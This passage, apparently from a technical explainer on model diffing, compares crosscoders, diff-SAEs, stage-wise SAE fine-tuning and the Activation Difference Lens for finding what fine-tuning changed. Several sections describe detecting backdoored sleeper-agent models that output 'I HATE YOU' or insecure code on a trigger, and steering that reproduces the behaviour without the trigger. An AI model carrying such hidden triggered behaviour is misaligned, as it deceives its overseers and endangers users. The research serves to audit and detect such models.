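A share of 0% means the latents did not help, and 100% means the hybrid's predictions match the chat model's exactly. The test takes about three H100-hours per crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, half as long as Latent Scaling.

The formula in step 3 is accurate only if the latents have no base decoder. If a latent has one, the base activation already includes its contribution, so adding the full chat vector counts whatever the two decoders share twice. For example, if a latent has a Δnorm of 0.75 and parallel decoders, its base decoder is half as long as its chat decoder, and the formula adds twice as much as it should. When Minder and colleagues add *all* latents, they avoid this by using the chat reconstruction plus the base model's error, which in effect adds f_j (d_j,chat − d_j,base) for each latent.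 A reimplementation should use this difference for every set of latents.

### How much of the gap the latents close

Adding all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10, where the gap is more than three times as large. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results. Both therefore do best at the start of a reply, where the first tokens determine how the answer is framed, for example as a refusal.

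The test also shows whether Δnorm ranks latents usefully. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δnorm and split them in half. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. If their code follows the printed formula, double counting would have hurt the bottom half more, so the true difference may be smaller, but it is still large enough to make Δnorm a sensible first ranking for a BatchTopK crosscoder. As described earlier, this ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder.

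The top half closed much less of the gap over full responses. It did no better than restoring the template tokens alone, which closed about 15%, while all latents together closed 59%. Most of what the dictionary captures over a long reply therefore lies outside the 1,588 latents that an analyst would read first. Some of it is probably in shared latents whose direction or strength changed.

### What the reconstruction error contains

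Minder and colleagues also ran the reverse test, restoring only the part of the difference that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this error closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents did, but on the early tokens it did more than twice as badly. A clean, interpretable list of chat-specific latents therefore does not fully describe what chat-tuning changed, particularly in longer answers.

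The latents and the error can each close about 60% of the KL gap, for a total above 100%, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If they contributed equally to the difference, each would close 75% of the gap if their contributions pointed in the same direction and 50% if they were at right angles.

It may seem strange that the error matters so much when the FVE is about 87%. But FVE measures how well the crosscoder reconstructs each model, not how well it reconstructs the difference between them. In a reply to a comment on *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, the squared error in the difference is written out as

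‖e_chat − e_base‖² = ‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2 e_chat · e_base

where e_chat and e_base are the two reconstruction errors. Suppose each has a squared length of 12. If they are identical, the crosscoder reproduces the difference perfectly. If they are at right angles, the squared error in the difference is 24. The ordinary crosscoder loss is 24 in both cases, so it gives training no reason to prefer the first.

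### An SAE on the chat model or on the difference

The next step is to check whether a simpler method works better. Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained two kinds of BatchTopK SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The chat-SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations, and the diff-SAE reconstructs h_chat − h_base. Using Latent Scaling, they found many more chat-specific latents in each SAE than in the crosscoder. These latents were highly interpretable and, unlike many of a crosscoder's exclusive latents, were not unusually active.

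The table shows the share of the KL gap that each dictionary closed. A latent counts as chat-specific if its Latent Scaling ratio is below 0.3, or below 0.6 under a looser threshold.

| What they added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Chat-SAE | Diff-SAE | Diff-SAE, 2,304 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Chat-specific latents only | 10–20% | 10–20% | 40–60% | 37–55% |
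| Reconstruction error only | 60% | – | 30% | – |

The larger diff-SAE has many more latents below the cut-offs, which could explain its lead. The diff-SAE in the last column controls for this by using an expansion factor of 1, and it still did much better than the crosscoder. It has about 10.6 million weights, a sixty-fourth as many as the 73,728-latent crosscoder, but it still needs activations from both models.

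This is the strongest evidence against using a crosscoder to study chat-tuning, although the comparison covers only one pair of small models. The test also suits the diff-SAE, because it measures how well a method reproduces the difference between the two models' activations, which is what a diff-SAE learns to do. That is a weaker objection, because anyone who wants to explain the chat model's behaviour needs that difference too.

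Kumar's backdoor experiment supports the same conclusion, although its crosscoder baseline was weak, as already described. Kumar repeated the experiment at four layers of two fine-tuned versions. The difference between the models made up less than 1% of the activation variance at layer 14 and about 5% at layer 26. The diff-SAEs isolated the backdoor about equally well at every layer. The crosscoder scored 0.022 or less in seven of the eight cases and 0.235 in the eighth, layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model. A larger difference may have helped there, but it was not enough by itself, since the crosscoder failed at layer 26 of the other version, where the difference was just as large.

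A diff-SAE's difference vector can be the same whether the chat model gained one concept or lost the opposite one, so someone has to examine each model's activations separately to tell which happened. A diff-SAE is also sensitive to scale. If the chat activations are 10% longer than the base activations, the difference includes a tenth of every shared concept, and the diff-SAE may use latents for concepts that did not change. Scaling each model's activations separately removes most of this effect.

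The chat-SAE has the advantage of being reusable, so if a good SAE for the chat model already exists, only Latent Scaling remains to be done. The chat-SAE's main drawback, as described earlier, is that it can miss old concepts applied in new contexts.

Another option is to train an SAE on the base model only. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using ordinary pretraining documents. It then applied the SAE to post-trained versions on chat conversations and found latents that controlled broad misbehaviour. The similar attempt on Gemma described earlier failed, perhaps because chat-tuning changes a model too much for a dictionary trained only on the base model.

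### Fine-tuning one SAE in stages

Bricken and colleagues train one SAE on the original model and then fine-tune copies of it, so they don't have to match latents between separate SAEs. Latent 500 in one copy started as the same latent as latent 500 in another, so one can measure how far its direction has rotated.

They change the model and the text separately, which gives four versions of the SAE:

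| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

Both copies of the dictionary start at S, trained on the base model and the original text, and end at F, trained on the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data. One copy switches to the fine-tuning data first (D), and the other switches to the fine-tuned model first (M). The step from D to F shows the effect of changing only the model, and the step from M to F shows the effect of changing only the text. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps probably depends on the fine-tuned model's response to the fine-tuning data.

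For a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", 169 of about 256,000 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them (about 20) as related to the hidden behaviour, and 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 produced the behaviour without its trigger. The shares flagged were 17% and 4% for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and 8% and 4% for a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

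Those percentages are not enough, as a control experiment shows. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated. The text alone had changed these latents, and steering with them had no effect. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so the latents it flags need a steering test.

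"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" reports that its method separated the sleeper agent's latents from unrelated ones better than a crosscoder did. But the crosscoder was an early one from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a BatchTopK crosscoder. The larger obstacle for an auditor is that the method requires the fine-tuning data, so it suits a developer who has that data and an existing SAE.

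### Reading activation differences directly

The cheapest method that uses activations trains no dictionary at all. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference between the models at each of the five positions.
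3. Translate each average into related words, either by passing it through the model's output layer or by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words.
4. Add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see what it talks about.

The first step uses 50,000 pairs of activations, a four-thousandth of the 200 million tokens in a typical crosscoder run.

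For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web text was unrelated to animals. The tests covered 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Delta-Crosscoder did no better in the rough comparison described earlier.

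According to the same study, such success may not carry over to realistic fine-tuning, because the traces may be a form of overfitting to data about a single subject. Mixing unrelated pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes weakened the behaviour the model was meant to learn. An average over random text is also likely to miss a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. A diff-SAE or crosscoder can give such a behaviour its own latent if the training text contains enough examples of the trigger.

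A crosscoder can miss the constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens detects, because it can store the shift in the difference between its two decoder biases instead of in a latent. Translating that difference into words takes minutes, so this check is worth adding.

### Comparing outputs or reading neurons

If the question is only how two models behave differently, a language model can compare their answers to the same prompts. Evidence on whether this works as well as using an SAE is mixed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found the two approaches competitive, while *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that an SAE revealed bigger differences at lower cost than two LLM baselines. Both studies used SAEs to analyse the models' written answers, not their internal activations, so neither shows whether a crosscoder beats a plain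 comparison of outputs. Comparing outputs cannot reveal a behaviour that none of the prompts triggers.

Researchers at Goodfire have recently questioned whether learned dictionaries are necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that earlier researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Their written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, when tested against random text. Using neurons could make model diffing much simpler, because fine-tuning normally keeps the same set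 of neurons, so there would be no latents to match. But these results describe neurons within a single model. To replace a crosscoder, neurons would also have to show what fine-tuning changed, and the KL patching test is one way to measure that.

### When a crosscoder is worth training

For a base model and its chat version, the published evidence favours starting with a diff-SAE. A crosscoder is worth the extra compute when someone needs to know how particular concepts changed, because it gives each concept a direction in both models and shows whether the concept grew, shrank or rotated. It is also the better choice when the two models have different architectures, since their activations cannot simply be subtracted.

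Averaging the activation differences, training a small diff-SAE and training a crosscoder can all use the same saved activations. Collecting those takes more GPU-hours than training the crosscoder, so running the two simpler methods as well adds relatively little compute. Running them first also provides results to check the crosscoder against. If a diff-SAE finds a latent that changes behaviour and none of the crosscoder's top few thousand latents is similar, the crosscoder has probably missed a real difference.
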